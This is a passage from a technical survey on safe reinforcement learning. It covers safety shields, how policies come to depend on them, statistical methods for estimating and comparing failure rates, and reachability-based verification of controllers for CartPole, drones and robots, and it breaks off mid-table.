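The CartPole network coped well with the longer pole, and the shield corrected it only eight times in 1,000 runs. The self-driving network had never trained with the added obstacle, so it could avoid a collision only if the shield intervened or its route happened to miss the obstacle. Its shield intervened about 108 times per run. Both systems had zero failures with a shield, even though only the CartPole policy was nearly safe by itself.

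These tests do not show that a shield keeps working when the environment changes. Each new shield used a model of the new environment, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how the old shields would have performed there.

### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

The networks in these experiments were trained without a shield, and one was added afterwards. A shield used during training can affect what the policy learns, and that effect depends on how the shield intervenes.

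Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking. In replacement, the shield substitutes a random safe action or the action of a fallback controller. In projection, it substitutes the nearest safe action, like the shield on Stolz and colleagues' vehicle. Masking is what a pre-shield does. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor drone, which could move only in a vertical plane, steady at one point despite random disturbances. All three methods used the same set of provably safe states, and the experiment covered five learning algorithms with ten training runs each.

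No shielded controller violated the safety condition during training or afterwards. The next table shows results from 30 test episodes with the drone for four of the algorithms. Rewards closer to zero are better, the percentages are the share of steps with an intervention, and "replacement" means a random safe action. The unshielded controllers were trained without any safeguard.

| Algorithm | Replacement: reward | Replacement: interventions | Projection: reward | Projection: interventions | Unshielded: reward | Unshielded: mean safety violation |
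|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% | −0.86 | 0.94 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | 2% | −0.34 | 46% | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% | −0.90 | 0.95 |
| SAC | −0.15 | 5% | −0.20 | 52% | −0.88 | 0.96 |

How much a shield appears to help depends a lot on the unshielded controller it is compared with. The shield appears to make a large improvement for three of these algorithms, but the unshielded PPO controller with discrete actions had no violations in the tests and earned a slightly higher reward than either shielded version.

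Projection led to more interventions than replacement with all four algorithms, and to a lower reward with three of them. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because the closest safe action is on the edge of what is permitted, so it tends to leave the drone in a state with few safe actions, where the policy's next proposal is more likely to need correcting. A random safe action usually lies further from the edge.

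Masking needs a different definition of intervention rate because the policy never proposes an unsafe action for the shield to replace. Krasowski and colleagues compare the average size of the set of safe actions during an episode with its size when the drone is at rest at its target. A masking figure of 0.28 therefore doesn't mean the shield changed 28% of the actions, and it can't be ranked against the rates in the table.

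The methods also need different amounts of computation. Replacement needs only one safe fallback action, however many actions there are. Masking discrete actions requires checking each one, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of actions. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave this problem without a solution, so a projecting shield also needs a fallback.

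### What the policy learns from an intervention

After the shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm can record the action that the policy proposed with the reward that the replacement earned, record the same pair with a penalty subtracted from the reward, or record the replacement as though the policy had chosen it.

On the drone task, Krasowski and colleagues found that when PPO recorded the random replacements as its own actions, the finished controllers needed interventions in 86% of steps with continuous actions and 82% with discrete ones. With a penalty, the rates were 10% and less than 1%. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, which isn't true of actions chosen by the shield. All four versions had zero violations, so they would have the same failure count, even though the shield chose most of the actions in two of them.

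Averaged over the five algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate for both replacement and projection. But the size of the penalty can be hard to set. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained a simulated robot to reach the right button among obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect on how often the shield acted. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its reward collapsed.

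The results may differ because the tasks differ. A drone that stays near its target does its job and keeps away from the boundary of the safe set. A robot that has to reach a button must pass near obstacles, and the easiest way for it to avoid interventions is to stay where it is.

Thumm and colleagues want fewer interventions because sudden braking is unpleasant for people nearby and hard on the robot. Their shield runs at a higher frequency than the policy, so it makes several checks during each of the policy's actions. Each check covers the next small part of the intended movement followed by an emergency stop. If the robot could collide with an obstacle anywhere along this path, the shield carries out the last stop it verified.

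Thumm and colleagues add a second check before an action begins, covering the whole action followed by a stop. If this path could lead to a collision, the program tries random actions until one passes, or looks for a nearby point that the robot can reach safely. If neither works, the robot performs a neutral action, such as applying no force. The emergency shield still guarantees safety, so the robot stays safe even if the extra check fails. The researchers report good performance, zero safety violations and few emergency interventions, both on a standard set of safety tasks and with a robot arm working beside a person.

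The shield may overrule many of the policy's decisions even when emergency interventions are rare, because the early check can replace an action without making the robot brake. The number of emergency stops is useful for judging comfort, but judging the policy requires the number of all replacements. The intervention rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per check. If each action lasts ten checks and the shield steps in at one of them, it has intervened in every action but in only one check out of ten.

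### Why a policy can come to depend on its shield

Projection can also remove the signal that would teach a policy to be safe by itself. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues analysed this effect in 2025, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, and call it action aliasing. Suppose an action is a single number, and only values up to 1 are safe. The projection is then

$$\Phi(u) = \min(u, 1).$$

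If the policy proposes 1.2, the vehicle carries out 1. If the policy proposes 5, the vehicle also carries out 1. Both proposals lead to the same next state and the same reward, so nothing in the reward favours 1.2 over 5. The slope of $\Phi$ is zero above 1, and if $J$ is the return as a function of the executed action, then

$$\frac{d}{du}\,J\big(\Phi(u)\big) = J'\big(\Phi(u)\big)\,\Phi'(u) = 0 \quad \text{for } u > 1.$$

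Learning by following this slope therefore gives the policy no reason to change its proposal.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to train with the projection. One treats it as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm receives only the proposed action and what followed. The other makes it the last layer of the policy and computes gradients through it, which takes extra computing. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable results are the same for both, so any difference in results comes from how well the policy learns.

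When the projection is inside the policy, the zero slope enters the calculation directly. If the projection is in the environment instead, a second network estimates how good each proposal is and learns about the flat region only indirectly. In the experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was inside the policy. With suitable corrections, however, this method matched or beat the improved version of the other method in a range of environments.

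A common correction is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the safe one, such as $k\,|u - \Phi(u)|$. If the safe action is 1, the penalty is $4k$ for a proposal of 5 and $0.2k$ for a proposal of 1.2, whereas a constant penalty would be the same for both. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by moving the policy's proposals closer to the safe range.

Suppose the limit is 1 and two policies propose actions of 1.2 and 5. Without a penalty, they have the same return, failure count and intervention rate while the shield is on. With the shield off, the first exceeds the limit slightly and the second reaches five times the limit. Training with the shield on does not favor the first policy, so good results with a shield are poor evidence of what the policy would do without one.

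The direct test is to train a policy with a shield, switch the shield off, and run the policy again from the same start states. The drone experiment by Krasowski and colleagues doesn't do this, because its unshielded controllers are different policies that were trained without a safeguard. An intervention rate of 86% strongly suggests that the policy depends on the shield, but it doesn't show how often the policy would fail without it. Some of the rejected actions may have been harmless, as a quarter of Oscillator's were. A low intervention rate doesn't rule out failures either, since the pendulum's rate per step was tiny and about 6% of its runs still had a failure.

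A policy's dependence on its shield matters most if the shield can switch off during use, as the one in Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control experiment did whenever the car's movement differed from the model. The policy then has to act without protection in situations that the designers did not model. If the shield always stays on and its model is right, a dependent policy is still safe, though it may brake often or make slow progress.

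### Three tests that separate the policy from the shield

To assign credit, researchers need to run the policy alone, the policy with its shield, and the fallback alone, all from the same start states. A hypothetical vehicle might give these results from 100 starts:

| What runs | Reached the goal | Crashed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Policy with shield | 92 | 0 | 8 |
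| Fallback alone | 55 | 0 | 45 |

The first two rows show the effect of the shield, which removed 20 crashes and added 12 arrivals and 8 timeouts. The totals don't show whether those timeouts came from starts where the unshielded policy crashed or from starts where it arrived, so only a start-by-start comparison can show whether the shield prevented some arrivals. The last two rows show the effect of the policy, which added 37 arrivals. If the fallback alone had reached the goal 91 times, there would be little reason to use the learned policy unless it was much faster.

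Zhu and colleagues come close to this design. They give failures for the network alone, and steps for the shielded network and the fallback. Adding the steps of the network alone would have shown how much the shield slows the controller. The fallback is also less independent of the network than the hypothetical table suggests, because the search for it imitates the network. For a pendulum with a tight limit on its control force, they could not train a safe linear controller directly, but they found one quickly by using the network as a guide, so that fallback is partly due to the network.

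For a policy trained behind a shield, "policy alone" can mean either that policy with its shield switched off or a second policy trained without a shield. Both are worth testing, because the first shows how much the finished policy depends on the shield, and the second, which is the comparison Krasowski and colleagues made, shows what the shield contributed during learning.

A mask has no fallback controller, so the equivalent of the third test is to choose randomly among the permitted actions. In the cruise-control experiment, the verified learner followed the lead car steadily from more start states after longer training. This suggests that it learned something, but finding out how many of its successes came from learning would require a comparison with random choice under the same mask.

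## How many episodes does a failure count need?

Every failure count so far comes from a limited number of episodes, so chance affects it. A controller with no failures in 1,000 episodes may have some in the next 1,000, and a gap of three failures between two controllers may disappear in a repeat test. The conclusions a count can support depend on the number of episodes, how researchers chose them, and how many networks they trained.

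### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each episode, and each episode is an independent random draw. The number of failures in $N$ episodes then follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(k \text{ failures}) = \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

The probability of no failures is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

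$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained in 1983.

After 1,000 episodes without a failure, a controller's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A controller with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without failing. By the same standard, researchers need about 3 million episodes without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a million episodes.

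Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. They point out that the company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles. A car that averages one accident per 100 million miles would have a 37% chance of completing a test of that length without one. To show with 95% confidence that the accident rate is lower than that, the company would need about 300 million miles without an accident, by the rule of three.

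In another experiment, a simulated humanoid robot was trained to stand without falling. A typical controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 300,000 episodes, more than were used for training, would still have about a 6.5% chance of recording no falls.

These limits hold only if the episodes are independent. If neither the controller nor the simulator involves chance, driving ten fixed routes 100 times each gives ten results, not 1,000. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that trials on real robots may be correlated because they share equipment or operators, or the robot runs continuously.

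Choosing a controller because it had no failures also invalidates the limit. Suppose developers test ten versions for 1,000 episodes each, and every version has a true failure rate of 0.3%. Each version has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, so there is a 40% chance that at least one does. Testing the chosen version again on new episodes avoids this problem. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to design learning algorithms, reports such a retest for programs selected for their high scores. On seven of nine tasks, the new score was slightly lower than the score used for selection.

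### Intervals for other counts

For a count of $k$ failures, the exact 95% interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$P(k \text{ or more failures} \mid p_L) = 0.025 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(k \text{ or fewer failures} \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

If $k$ is zero, the lower limit is zero. For 1,000 episodes, the intervals are as follows.

| Failures | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% |
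| 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

The upper limit for zero failures is 0.37% here, compared with 0.30% under the rule of three, because this interval allows 2.5% for error on each side, while the rule of three puts all 5% on one side. The choice matters more in small tests. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* gives a two-sided lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, while the one-sided limit would be 86.1%.

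Zhu and colleagues tested a pendulum network without a shield and recorded 60 failures in 1,000 runs. If each failure was in a separate run, the 95% confidence interval for the network's failure rate is about 4.6% to 7.7%.

Many robot experiments have only ten trials per setting. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a common approximation to the exact interval. With no successes in ten trials, it runs from 0% to 28%, and with three successes, from 11% to 60%. The same numbers apply to failures, so a robot that never fails in ten trials could still have a failure rate above 25%.

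### Comparing two failure counts

When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in CartPole, the unshielded network failed 3 times in 1,000 runs and the shielded one never failed. A standard way to compare such counts is Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split the failures at least this unevenly. If both controllers were equally safe, each failure would be about equally likely to come from either one. All three would come from the unshielded controller about one time in eight, and all three from the shielded one equally often, so the two-sided $p$-value is 0.25. For $k$ failures against none, with $N$ episodes each, it is

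$$p\text{-value} = 2\,\binom{N}{k}\Big/\binom{2N}{k} \approx 2^{\,1-k}.$$

When two controllers are each run for 1,000 episodes, the p-value is 0.062 for five failures against none and 0.031 for six against none. Six is therefore the smallest number of failures that differs significantly from none at the usual threshold of 0.05.

As long as failures are rare, the number of episodes hardly affects the $p$-value for given failure counts. Six failures against none gives nearly the same $p$-value after 1,000 episodes as after a million. Running more episodes helps because it gives a weak controller more chances to fail. If one controller fails in 0.1% of episodes and the other never fails, each needs about 7,900 episodes for an 80% chance of a significant result.

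Larger counts can be inconclusive too. Two of the pendulum networks described earlier failed 41 and 60 times in 1,000 runs each. If each failure was in a separate run, Fisher's test gives a $p$-value of about 0.07, so the counts are only weak evidence that the first network was safer.

Planning a test to compare two controllers requires a guess at each one's success or failure rate. *Physical AI* calculates that telling success rates of 60% and 70% apart takes about 356 independent trials per controller, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The same calculation for failure rates of 1% and 0.5% gives about 4,700 episodes per controller. Most tests on real robots are far smaller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, describes an example with 20 trials per controller and a gap of 18 percentage points in success rates. The controller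 with the lower measured rate still had more than a one-in-ten chance of being the better one.

### Pairing on start states and random seeds

Running both controllers from the same start states can make a comparison much more sensitive. Suppose A fails from 100 of 1,000 starts and B fails from 80. Fisher's test gives a $p$-value of about 0.14. But if the researchers saved the results for each start, they might find this:

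| | B fails | B doesn't fail |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 75 | 25 |
| A doesn't fail | 5 | 895 |

The 75 starts from which both fail are probably just difficult, and neither they nor the 895 from which neither fails show which controller is safer. Only the other 30 starts do. If the controllers were equally safe, those 30 would split like coin tosses. McNemar's test, which *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* uses for matched comparisons, calculates how unusual the actual split is. If only A fails from $b$ starts and only B fails from $c$, its exact form for unequal $b$ and $c$ is

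$$p\text{-value} = 2\sum_{j=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{j}\Big(\frac{1}{2}\Big)^{b+c}.$$

If controller A alone fails in 25 paired episodes and controller B alone fails in 5, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0003. The total failure counts are 100 for A and 80 for B, but the paired data give strong evidence that B is safer.

Pairing doesn't help when failures are very rare. If A fails from three starts and B from none, the formula gives $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$, the same as Fisher's test.

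If the environment involves chance, researchers can also give both controllers the same random seed for each episode, so that both face the same random events, such as gusts of wind. Once the controllers act differently, the simulator may use its random numbers for different events, so the match may not last the whole episode. The comparison is still fair, but it loses some of the sensitivity gained from sharing seeds.

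### Adding episodes until the result is clear

Testing for a difference after 50 episodes, then running 50 more and testing again if the result is unclear, makes a false positive more likely, because each test is another chance to get one. In simulations reported in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), repeating a test designed for a fixed number of trials pushed the false positive rate above the intended 5%.

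One proposed sequential test lets the researcher check the results after every pair of trials. Before testing starts, the researcher sets the maximum number of trials and the acceptable rate of false positives. The method then divides that rate among the checks and calculates how extreme the results must be at each check to stop testing. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

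The number of trials saved depends on the gap between the success rates. For two controllers that folded a towel in 56% and 92% of trials, the test reached a decision after 19 of a possible 50 trials each. For a robot putting a carrot on a plate, 100 trials per setting were not enough to separate success rates of 59% and 68%, or of 68% and 76%. Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting gaps of this size takes about 500 trials, roughly ten times as many as is usual in robot studies. They also warn that an undecided test doesn't show that two controllers are equally good.

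One of the simulated tasks is closer to a comparison of rare failures. Two controllers stacked a cube in 0% and 3% of trials. The new test needed 225 trials of each controller to distinguish them, while two earlier methods needed 329 and 417. Comparing failure rates of 0% and 3% would work the same way.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to scores with partial credit and to continuous measures, such as the smoothness of a movement. It reports that this takes up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that use only success or failure. A safety test could score each episode by the smallest distance to an obstacle. This score would be informative even if nothing crashed, but a controller that keeps a greater distance on average may still crash more often.

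### One trained network or a training method

A failure count describes the networks tested, but many papers use it to compare training methods. The same method can produce a different network each time, because a random seed determines the initial weights and exploratory actions. A million episodes without a failure put an upper bound of about 3 in a million on one network's failure rate, but they are much weaker evidence about the network that the next training run would produce.

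The formula for zero failures also works for training runs, where a bad run is one that produces a network with an unacceptable failure rate. If researchers train one network and it is good, the upper limit on the share of bad runs is 95%. The limit falls to 26% if ten runs are all good, and to 5.8% if fifty are.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained controllers 100 times on each of 59 simulated tasks. On a task that involved swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs with PPO, a widely used algorithm, failed to learn it. A researcher who trained only three networks would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures. Someone who deploys a single network needs to know the spread between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that this spread stays the same as researchers add runs, while the confidence interval for the mean narrows.

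The mean is also unstable if runs either succeed or fail completely. *RLDISCOVER* reports an average score of −178.6 on MountainCar from three runs of a learning algorithm, and −144.9 from ten runs of the same algorithm. Only one of the first three runs reached the goal, compared with eight of the ten.

To decide whether to add training runs or test episodes, researchers can estimate how much each contributes to the error. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, did this for networks that search for a red ball in a small grid world. The study trained 30 networks with memory and 30 without, and tested each on the same 64 maps. For a fixed set of maps, the variance of the average score is

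$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of training seeds, $n_m$ the number of maps and $n_r$ the number of tests per map. The three variances in the numerators come from differences between trained networks, from some networks finding certain maps easier than others do, and from chance within a test. More maps or tests reduce only the last two terms. The first shrinks only if researchers train more networks.

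In this experiment, detecting a 10-point difference in success rate required 11 pairs of networks trained from the same seeds, and detecting a 5-point difference required 43. Testing each network three times instead of once reduced the 43 pairs only to 36. But chance in the tests caused 76% of the variation in the yes-or-no verdict on whether a network had learned the task, and repeating the tests changed this verdict for 8 of the 30 networks with memory. Labeling a controller "safe" if its average cost is below 25 is also a yes-or-no verdict, so it may be similarly unstable for controllers near the limit.

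Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that three to ten training runs per task were usual. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from the results to see how much published scores could vary by chance. Reliable median scores needed 50 to 100 runs, more than most projects could do. They recommended reporting interval estimates and using the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and so varies less. The interquartile mean is a poor choice for safety because it leaves out the worst quarter of the scores, so it could be perfect even if one training run in five produced a dangerous controller.

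Ten training runs are still common in 2026. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten after measuring how far the 95% interval extended on either side of the mean score. Averaged across tasks, this distance was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten runs, it ranged from about 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with twenty because the first three happened to have similar scores, so a narrow interval from three runs does not always mean that the estimate is precise.

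Some researchers train many more networks when the tasks are small. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the same 50 training seeds for every version of its method and compares the versions seed by seed. If none of the 50 runs succeeds, it gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 7.1% for the chance that a new run would succeed.

### Estimating a rate by importance sampling

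Importance sampling can estimate a low failure rate with fewer episodes. Researchers deliberately test difficult start states more often than they occur in use, then give each failure a weight to correct for this. If $P(x)$ is the probability of start state $x$ in use, $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, and $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ failed and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, c_i.$$

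Suppose a car meets ice on 1% of its trips, crashes on 1% of those, and never crashes otherwise. Its crash rate is then 0.01%, so 10,000 ordinary episodes would have one crash on average. If the researchers put ice in half of the episodes instead, they can expect 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, which is the correct 0.01%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.5%, fifty times too high.

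The estimate is right on average only if the test can draw every start state from which the controller might fail. If the car could also crash in fog and the test never included fog, the estimate would be too low. If the test included fog too rarely, the estimate would usually be too low but occasionally far too high, because a single crash in fog would have a very large weight.

It is hard to know which start states to favour. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict failures from the start state, using data from earlier versions of the controller, which failed more often and so provided more examples of failure. The test then draws ordinary start states and keeps each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure rate. This minimises the variance of the estimate if the predictions are right. Wrong predictions increase its variance but don't bias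 it, as long as the predicted failure rate is above zero for every start state from which the controller could fail.

Importance sampling can also help developers choose between controllers. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller from different points in training. In ordinary random episodes, 36 of them never failed, so the test gave no basis for choosing among those 36. With importance sampling, they could pick a version more than three times as reliable as the one ordinary testing led to.

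### Searching for a failure

A tester who only wants to find a failure can concentrate on the start states that look most dangerous, which is called adversarial search. Uesato and colleagues drew a batch of possible start states, ran the controller from the one with the highest predicted failure rate, and repeated this with new batches until the controller failed. The next table shows how many episodes each kind of test took. In the driving task, a failure is a collision with a wall.

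| Aim | Driving: random | Driving: guided | Humanoid: random | Humanoid: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median of five controllers) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor guided both the search and the importance sampling. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate took over 400 times as many episodes as finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover all the ways the controller can fail. For the humanoid, the search took about 6 minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the search was about 61 times faster than random testing.

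A search doesn't give a failure rate by itself. One failure in 33 episodes would suggest a rate of 3%, over 3,000 times the humanoid's actual rate. Developers can still study the failure and add its start state to the training data.

A search can also miss failures, because the predictor relies on the finished controller failing in ways similar to its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues also reran every start state that had caused a failure during training. For one humanoid controller, none of these states caused a failure any more, but random testing showed that it could still fall from other starts.

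## What does a proof add to a count of zero failures?

A controller that never fails in 1,000 random test episodes could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, by the rule of three. A proof can rule out failures, but only for the start states and number of steps it covers.

In an environment without chance, let $B_n$ be the set of start states in $S_0$ from which a controller enters an unsafe state within $n$ steps. A test of $N$ episodes without a failure and a proof support different claims about this set:

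$$\text{test: } s_0^{(1)}, \dots, s_0^{(N)} \notin B_n \qquad\qquad \text{proof: } B_n = \varnothing.$$

The test shows that $N$ particular start states are outside $B_n$. If the researchers drew them at random, the probability of drawing a start state from $B_n$ is probably small. The proof shows that $B_n$ is empty.

A proof that a controller is safe from every start state in a range holds however often each state occurs, but a test result depends on those frequencies. Suppose a CartPole controller fails only if the pole starts close to the right-hand limit of its range. Random draws seldom produce such a start, so a test could record zero failures. That result would be misleading for a machine with a badly adjusted release, which might start the pole there every time. A proof for the whole range would rule out this failure.

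Choosing among several controllers weakens a test record of zero failures, but not a proof. If developers run a verifier on ten versions and keep the one it proves safe, the proof is as good as if they had tried only that version.

### One step of reachability analysis

A small example shows how reachability analysis works on a decision tree. A cart has a position $x$ and a velocity $v$. At each step, its position changes by $v$, and a push changes its velocity by 0.1 to the right or left. The tree's only rule is to push right if $x \le 0$ and left otherwise. The cart can start at any position from −0.2 to 0.2, with any velocity from −0.1 to 0.1, so the start states form a box.

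The analysis first cuts this box at $x = 0$, because the controller acts differently on the two sides. From every state in the left piece, the controller pushes the cart to the right, and the next state lies in a new box with positions from −0.3 to 0.1 and velocities from 0 to 0.2. The right piece gives another box, with positions from −0.1 to 0.3 and velocities from −0.2 to 0. Together, the two boxes contain every state that the cart can reach in one step.

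König and colleagues do the same for larger trees. If the tree has $L$ regions $R_1, \dots, R_L$, with action $a_j$ in region $R_j$, one step of the analysis is

$$\hat S_{i+1} = \bigcup_{b \in \hat S_i}\ \bigcup_{j=1}^{L} \big\{\hat f(b \cap R_j,\ a_j)\big\}.$$

Here $\hat S_i$ is the collection of boxes at step $i$, and $\hat f$ moves a piece forward one step and encloses the result in a box.

A "safe" verdict is a proof because the boxes contain every reachable state at each step. They contain all the start states at step 0. If they contain every reachable state at step $i$, they also do at step $i+1$, because the cuts leave nothing out and each new box encloses the whole moved piece. If no box up to step $n$ contains an unsafe state, no episode in the model can reach one by then. König and colleagues also round every bound outwards, so errors in the computer's arithmetic can't leave a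 reachable state outside its box.

False alarms arise because a box can contain states the system never reaches. In the example, the left piece's new box has a corner where the position is −0.3 and the velocity is 0.2. The cart can reach position −0.3 only from $x = -0.2$ and $v = -0.1$, and its velocity is then 0. Half of the box's area consists of states the cart can't reach from the left piece.

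Suppose the cart must not go faster than 0.15 when it is more than 0.25 to the left of the centre. The box contains states that break this rule, so the verdict is "unsafe". This is a false alarm, because after one step the cart's speed in that part of the track is always below 0.05. The false alarm disappears if the analysis also cuts the start box at $v = 0$. The slower half of the left piece then reaches positions from −0.3 to 0 at speeds of at most 0.1, and the faster half never goes further left than −0.2.

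Smaller pieces give tighter results but take more memory. A tree of depth 7, like those König and colleagues trained, has up to 128 regions, so one box can become 128 boxes in a single step. Their program discards a box if another box with the same action contains it, which loses no information. It never merges separate boxes into a larger one, so the number of boxes can keep growing until memory is full.

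Slanted shapes called zonotopes would avoid the false alarm in the example, because they fit the moved piece exactly. But cutting a zonotope along the tree's boundaries usually leaves a shape that isn't a zonotope, so the program has to enclose that shape in a slightly larger zonotope. König and colleagues use boxes for CartPole, where the controllers often switch actions, and zonotopes for MountainCar, where position and velocity are closely linked.

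### Why "not verified" does not mean "unsafe"

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes soundness from completeness in verification methods. A sound method never declares an incorrect system correct, and a complete method never declares a correct system incorrect. Reachability analysis with boxes is sound but not complete.

Unlike a proof of safety, a search for failing episodes can show that a controller is unsafe in the model. One failing episode is enough, but finding none does not prove that the controller is safe. Researchers who use both methods may get a proof of safety, a concrete failure, or neither.

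König and colleagues measured how often their alarms were false. In a single step of the CartPole analysis, the typical box was at most 0.02% wider than necessary. But if a box extends even slightly across one of the tree's boundaries, the program creates an extra piece with a different action, and that piece can move far from any state the system really reaches.

To see how much this matters, they re-examined 21 CartPole violations that the analysis had reported. For each one, they divided the responsible part of the start box into 16 smaller boxes and verified each separately. In 16 of the 21 cases, verification found no violation in any of the smaller boxes up to and including the reported step, so the original alarm was false, though the controller might still fail at a later step.

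On MountainCar, nearly all the missing proofs corresponded to real failures. The researchers divided the start positions into 1,024 intervals for each of six controllers, and had no proof for 2,737 intervals in total. They simulated 1,024 episodes from each of these intervals. At least one episode missed the goal in 2,698 intervals, and the other 39 remained undecided.

### Controllers with near-perfect scores

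König and colleagues also tried to verify six CartPole controllers with an average return of at least 490 out of 500. None was proved safe for 200 steps, and one was proved safe for only 27. All six were proved safe for 10 steps, the most that earlier proofs for decision trees on this task had covered.

Sampling found real failures before step 200 in two of the six controllers. One was the controller that failed from 12 of 100 million start states. A test would need about 25 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Since 12 is a small count, the number of episodes needed could plausibly be anywhere from 14 million to 48 million. König and colleagues report no real failures for the other four, so those remain undecided.

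Their method, VESPA, is mainly meant to repair controllers that fail verification. When a box leaves the safe set, the program traces it back by up to ten steps to find where the problem began. Half of the episodes in the next round of training start from there, and the program verifies the new controller. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with only ordinary start states. They ran each version 48 times on CartPole, with up to 11 rounds of training.

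| CartPole | Before repair | VESPA | Ordinary start states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean verified horizon | 63.8 steps | at least 92.7 steps | at least 85.2 steps |
| Mean return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Runs that reached the memory limit | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

The procedure keeps a new controller only if its verified horizon is at least as long as the previous one's, so the mean could not have fallen in either version. The comparison between the two versions is therefore better evidence than the rise from 63.8 to 92.7. VESPA's main advantage was speed. It reached a mean of 85.1 steps after two rounds, while training from ordinary start states took ten rounds.

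The repaired controllers were proved safe for more steps but had lower returns, so on average the pole fell sooner. These results are compatible, because a proof for 93 steps doesn't rule out a fall at step 94. König and colleagues suggest that the return dropped because the extra training episodes ended at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. The median return after repair was still 492, so a minority of the controllers account for most of the drop.

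No run produced a proof for all 200 steps. When the program runs out of memory, the verified horizon shows only how far the analysis got, and the controller may be safe for much longer. The researchers had also left out 13 training seeds because the program ran out of memory before reaching a verdict on the original controllers. The average of 63.8 steps therefore covers only controllers on which the analysis reached an "unsafe" verdict, and these may not be typical.

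MountainCar has two state variables instead of four, and only the position varies at the start. The property is also different. König and colleagues call a controller safe if it reaches the goal within 200 steps from every start state:

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0\ \ \exists t \le 200: \ s_t \in G.$$

A proof of this property rules out timeouts but not unsafe states along the way. None of the original controllers had a proof for every start position, and on average proofs covered 55.7% of the start intervals. After at most five rounds, 53 of 60 VESPA runs had a complete proof, compared with 46 of 60 runs with ordinary start states. The mean return rose from 84 to 92 in both versions. The reward in this task favours reaching the goal quickly, so training for the property also improved the score.

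### Verified horizon and coverage

A verifier that can't prove safety for every start state may still prove it for most of them. Coverage, the share of start states proved safe, can only fall as the number of steps grows, and the verified horizon is the last step at which it is still 100%. One difficult start region can therefore keep the verified horizon short even if coverage is high.

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* reports both measures alongside test results from 10 million sampled start states. It compares a method that trains controllers to be verifiable with five that train them to avoid unsafe states without proving anything. The next table shows four of the six controllers for a drone flying among obstacles in three dimensions.

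| Controller | Verified horizon | Coverage at 15 steps | Safe in tests, 15 steps | Safe in tests, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
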